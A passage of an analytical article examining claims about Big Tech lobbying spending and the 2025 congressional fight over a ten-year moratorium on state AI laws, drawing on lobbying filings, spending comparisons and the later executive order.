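Session days are a poor unit for measuring lobbying spending, because companies also pay their lobbyists when Congress is away, and the reports include work aimed at the White House and federal agencies. Dividing spending in the first half of 2025 by session days instead of all 181 days raised the daily figure by about 60 percent.

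In 2026 Issue One switched to calculating daily spending by calendar days. It reported $226,000 a day for the first quarter, the figure in Munis's headline, and $230,000 for the half-year. By the same method, the eight companies spent about $199,000 a day in the first half of 2025, and the wider list of eleven spent about $210,000. Daily spending by those eleven therefore rose by 10 percent. Comparing the 2026 figures with the $320,000 a day reported in July 2025 wrongly suggests a fall of more than a quarter, because the earlier figure was not based on calendar days.

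## What do the filings show about the fight over the state AI moratorium?

Minkin linked the $36 million to a provision of H.R. 1 that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Congress considered the provision for seven weeks, from mid-May to 1 July 2025.

### The provision's path through Congress

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the state AI moratorium on 13 May. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was a leading opponent of the ban. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), she noted that states could still have passed AI laws, but would have had little reason to pass laws they could not enforce.

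The House passed H.R. 1 on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The ban was one section of that budget bill (section 43201 of U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025)), so the vote shows little about how many members wanted it. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, House Republicans had changed the ban's wording shortly before the vote. It now applied to state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, and it exempted laws that impose criminal penalties.

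Senate rules bar provisions with no real budgetary effect from a reconciliation bill, so the Senate version had to tie the moratorium to federal spending. On 5 June, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, released a text that required states to observe the moratorium to receive funding from BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal programme to extend broadband. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes preemption, argues that the funding condition was a formality and that this first Senate text would have bound every state regardless.

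Cruz revised the text later in June. He called the ban a "temporary pause", added $500 million to the broadband programme, and said the condition would apply only to the new money. Cantwell disputed that last claim in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The federal government had already committed the original $42.45 billion to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. The text barred them from doing so until they certified that they would not enforce AI laws. Utah, for example, had yet to commit $317 million and had an AI disclosure law in force.

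The wording supports Cantwell's reading. Tech Policy Press' *Senate may force states to choose between AI oversight and universal broadband* pointed out that a drafter who wanted to restrict only the $500 million could have referred to the subsection that provided it.

Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, on a five-year ban with some exemptions. She abandoned the deal on 30 June. In a statement to MeriTalk, reported in *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, she said that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". That evening she, Cantwell, Susan Collins and Ed Markey submitted an amendment to delete the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

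The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed, according to the floor log in the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Cruz voted to remove his own provision, so the count exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium had been. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) gives better evidence, reporting that the moratorium had struggled to find enough support before the vote. Some Republicans thought their states had good AI laws, and some did not want to risk broadband grants.

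### The arguments over preemption

Supporters of the moratorium argued that AI products cross state lines and that developers could have to follow fifty different sets of rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this case to a Senate committee in May 2025. This is a reasonable argument for a national standard, but the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI rules without setting one. Blackburn objected for this reason, saying that Congress should first pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law that would override state law.

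Opponents emphasised the protections people would lose. Cantwell's summary lists a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, a California law requiring developers to disclose their training data, and bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and several cities. It also lists seventeen states whose privacy laws let consumers opt out of automated profiling. Victims of sexually explicit deepfakes would have lost the right to sue under state law, though prosecutors could still have brought criminal charges.

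Some of her examples are less certain. She writes only that the ban "could" have applied to Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people against imitations of their voices. But the law was a sensitive subject for Blackburn, who represents Nashville's musicians.

Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), a press release from Cantwell's side, lists forty state attorneys general as opponents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also names Republican governors and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", and did not mention the Republican officials.

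### Which companies backed the ban?

Minkin wrote that the ban was "heavily backed by Big Tech", but she didn't name a company or cite a statement. The best support for her claim is a June 2025 Financial Times report that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass it. Her list includes three of those four companies.

OpenAI and Google had also asked for preemption in writing. Both answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy in March 2025, two months before the House committee acted. OpenAI proposed relief from state AI bills for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Both companies wanted much of what the ten-year ban later offered, though it did not yet exist for them to endorse.

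Nvidia made its clearest statement later, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke out against state AI regulation on 3 December 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project.

The claim is weakest for the smaller social media companies. Minkin gives no evidence that ByteDance, Snap or X supported the moratorium. ByteDance had a more urgent problem, the law that threatened to ban TikTok. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) lists that law, content moderation and children's online safety as the company's second-quarter lobbying topics.

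Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument" and called for a federal rule requiring AI developers to be open about their safety practices. "Big Tech" therefore describes the moratorium's backers fairly well if it means the largest companies, but neither the AI industry nor Minkin's eight companies can be treated as a bloc.

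### How the filings describe H.R. 1

The companies' second-quarter lobbying reports (LD-2s) are not enough to determine who supported the moratorium, because filers do not have to state a side. Some reports identify the issue more precisely than others.

| Filer | Description of H.R. 1, April–June 2025 | Provision identified |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Number and title | None |
| Google | "Budget Reconciliation", number and title | None |
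| Microsoft | "tax provisions" | Tax |
| Anthropic | "provisions related to artificial intelligence" | AI, without mention of state law |
| Encode | Preemption of state AI legislation and of state technology laws | The moratorium |

Encode, an advocacy group that campaigned against the ban, filed the most specific disclosure. Its *Lobbying Report* also mentions "digital infrastructure grants", meaning the broadband money. Encode spent $50,000 in total on federal lobbying that quarter (U.S. Senate, 2025), less than a hundredth of what Meta spent. Meta and Google could also have named the provision, since Encode did so with only two lobbyists.

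Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* mentions H.R. 1 only under taxation, but it can be reconciled with the Financial Times's account. Its entry for "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence (AI), including Facial Recognition" is broad enough to cover the moratorium. Trade associations may also have lobbied on Microsoft's behalf, and their contacts would not appear in its filing.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* mentions the bill's AI provisions, but Anthropic opposed the moratorium. A mention of those provisions in a filing therefore does not show that a company supported the moratorium.

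OpenAI and Nvidia tend to describe their lobbying in general terms. OpenAI's second-quarter topics included AI and copyright, according to Axios. Its computer industry entry in the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 reads "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Nvidia's first-quarter topics, reproduced by Quiver Quantitative (2025), were mostly chips, export controls and AI, but that filing covers a period before the moratorium was proposed. By the third quarter, Nvidia was lobbying on H.R. 5388, a bill for uniform national AI rules, according to Legis1.

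H.R. 1 gave these companies other reasons to lobby. Minkin herself writes that Meta stood to benefit heavily from its tax provisions. According to Quiver Quantitative, Google's second-quarter lobbying topics included a reduced tax rate on certain foreign earnings and the treatment of research costs, which companies had to deduct over several years. The final law let them deduct domestic research costs immediately.

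One outside firm's *Lobbying Report* lists H.R. 1 twice, once under artificial intelligence and once under "discriminatory foreign tax regimes". The same two lobbyists handled both issues. They had previously worked for senior Senate Republicans, one as Mitch McConnell's policy director and the other as John Cornyn's chief of staff. Most filings don't separate the two issues, so a mention of H.R. 1 alone could refer to either or both.

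Lobbying on the budget was common. In the second quarter, 4,396 organisations lobbied on the federal budget and appropriations, more than on any other issue, according to OpenSecrets data published by KION (2025).

### Did spending rise while Congress debated the ban?

The six companies in Issue One's April edition together spent about $2 million less on lobbying in the second quarter than in the first, although Minkin wrote that Big Tech pushed the moratorium provision "during the second quarter".

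Some of that drop could be seasonal, so comparing with the same quarters of 2024 is fairer. Minkin gave percentage changes for the first quarter in April and for the half-year in July, which together allow estimates of the 2024 amounts for four companies.

| Company | Q1 2024 (estimate) | Q2 2024 (estimate) | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q2 change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.6 million | $6.0 million | $8.0 million | $5.8 million | about −3% |
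| Alphabet | $3.7 million | $3.6 million | $3.8 million | $4.0 million | about +10% |
| ByteDance | $2.7 million | $3.4 million | $2.8 million | $2.6 million | about −24% |
| OpenAI | $340,000 | $480,000 | $560,000 | $620,000 | about +29% |

Meta's spending fell between the first and second quarters of both 2024 and 2025, so the 2025 drop is partly a regular pattern. Comparing the second quarters allows for this pattern and still shows no surge. Meta spent slightly less in the second quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, or about the same if the higher of its two reported amounts is correct.

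The six companies together also must have spent less in the second quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, because their half-year total barely changed while their first-quarter spending rose. The drop was probably about $500,000. ByteDance cut its spending by more than that, so the other five together spent slightly more than a year earlier. Much of the increase came from Alphabet, and Waymo may account for some of it.

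Nvidia cut its lobbying spending by about a third between the first quarter and the second, while OpenAI's rose slightly. Anthropic, which opposed the moratorium, increased its spending from $360,000 to $910,000, by far the fastest growth of any of these companies.

These figures are evidence against a large, expensive campaign for the moratorium, but they don't rule out a cheaper one. The provision was before Congress for only about half of the quarter. A company can also move its existing lobbyists from one bill to another without spending more, and a phone call from a chief executive costs little. Minkin's description of the push as an attempt "to cash in on years of lobbying" is consistent with this.

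### Did the spending buy results?

In July, Minkin argued that the episode "underscored Big Tech's escalating political muscle", even though the companies had lost. She has a point, because a proposal to suspend state AI laws for a decade passed the House and came close to a deal in the Senate. Few industries could expect to get that far. But she credits civil society groups and key lawmakers with stopping it, and their success is evidence of limits on the industry's power. In January 2026, Issue One wrote that the past year's lobbying "spending paid off". If both defeat and victory count as evidence of the industry's strength, no outcome could count against the argument, so the outcomes do little to support it.

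The victory Issue One meant was an executive order. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reported after the July vote that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had promised to keep working for preemption. House Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill in the autumn but gave up in early December. President Trump then issued the order on 11 December, without Congress.

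His order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to withhold some remaining broadband money from states that had them, which revived part of Cruz's approach. He also asked for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

Issue One overstates the order's effect by saying it "imposed a moratorium on AI regulation". A president cannot repeal a state law, so state AI laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Issue One also writes that the order blocks state efforts to protect children online, but Trump exempted child safety laws from the preemption he asked his advisers to draft.

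The filings do not show that lobbying produced the order. Google's *Lobbying Report* for that quarter lists contacts with the House and Senate on generative AI, but none with the White House. This proves little about Google's influence, because its reports leave out its executives' meetings. Huang appealed only about a week before the order, but the White House had favoured limits on state AI laws since at least July, when its AI Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules in funding decisions.

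Research on lobbying gives some reason to doubt that money decided the July vote. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington. The side with more resources was hardly more likely to win, and on most of the issues policy did not change. The researchers argue that defenders of existing policy have an advantage, and that rich and poor organisations often end up on the same side. Both applied to the moratorium. Its opponents only had to keep the law as it was, and they included state governments and a well-funded AI company as well as small groups like Encode.

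Lobbying may have more effect on taxes. Brian Richter, Krislert Samphantharak and Jeffrey Timmons found in *Lobbying and Taxes* (2009) that companies that spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower effective tax rates in the next. This is a correlation, and companies that expect a tax break may lobby more to secure it. Still, the finding concerns narrow benefits that attract little public opposition, like the deduction for research costs in H.R. 1, which became law three days after the Senate removed the moratorium.
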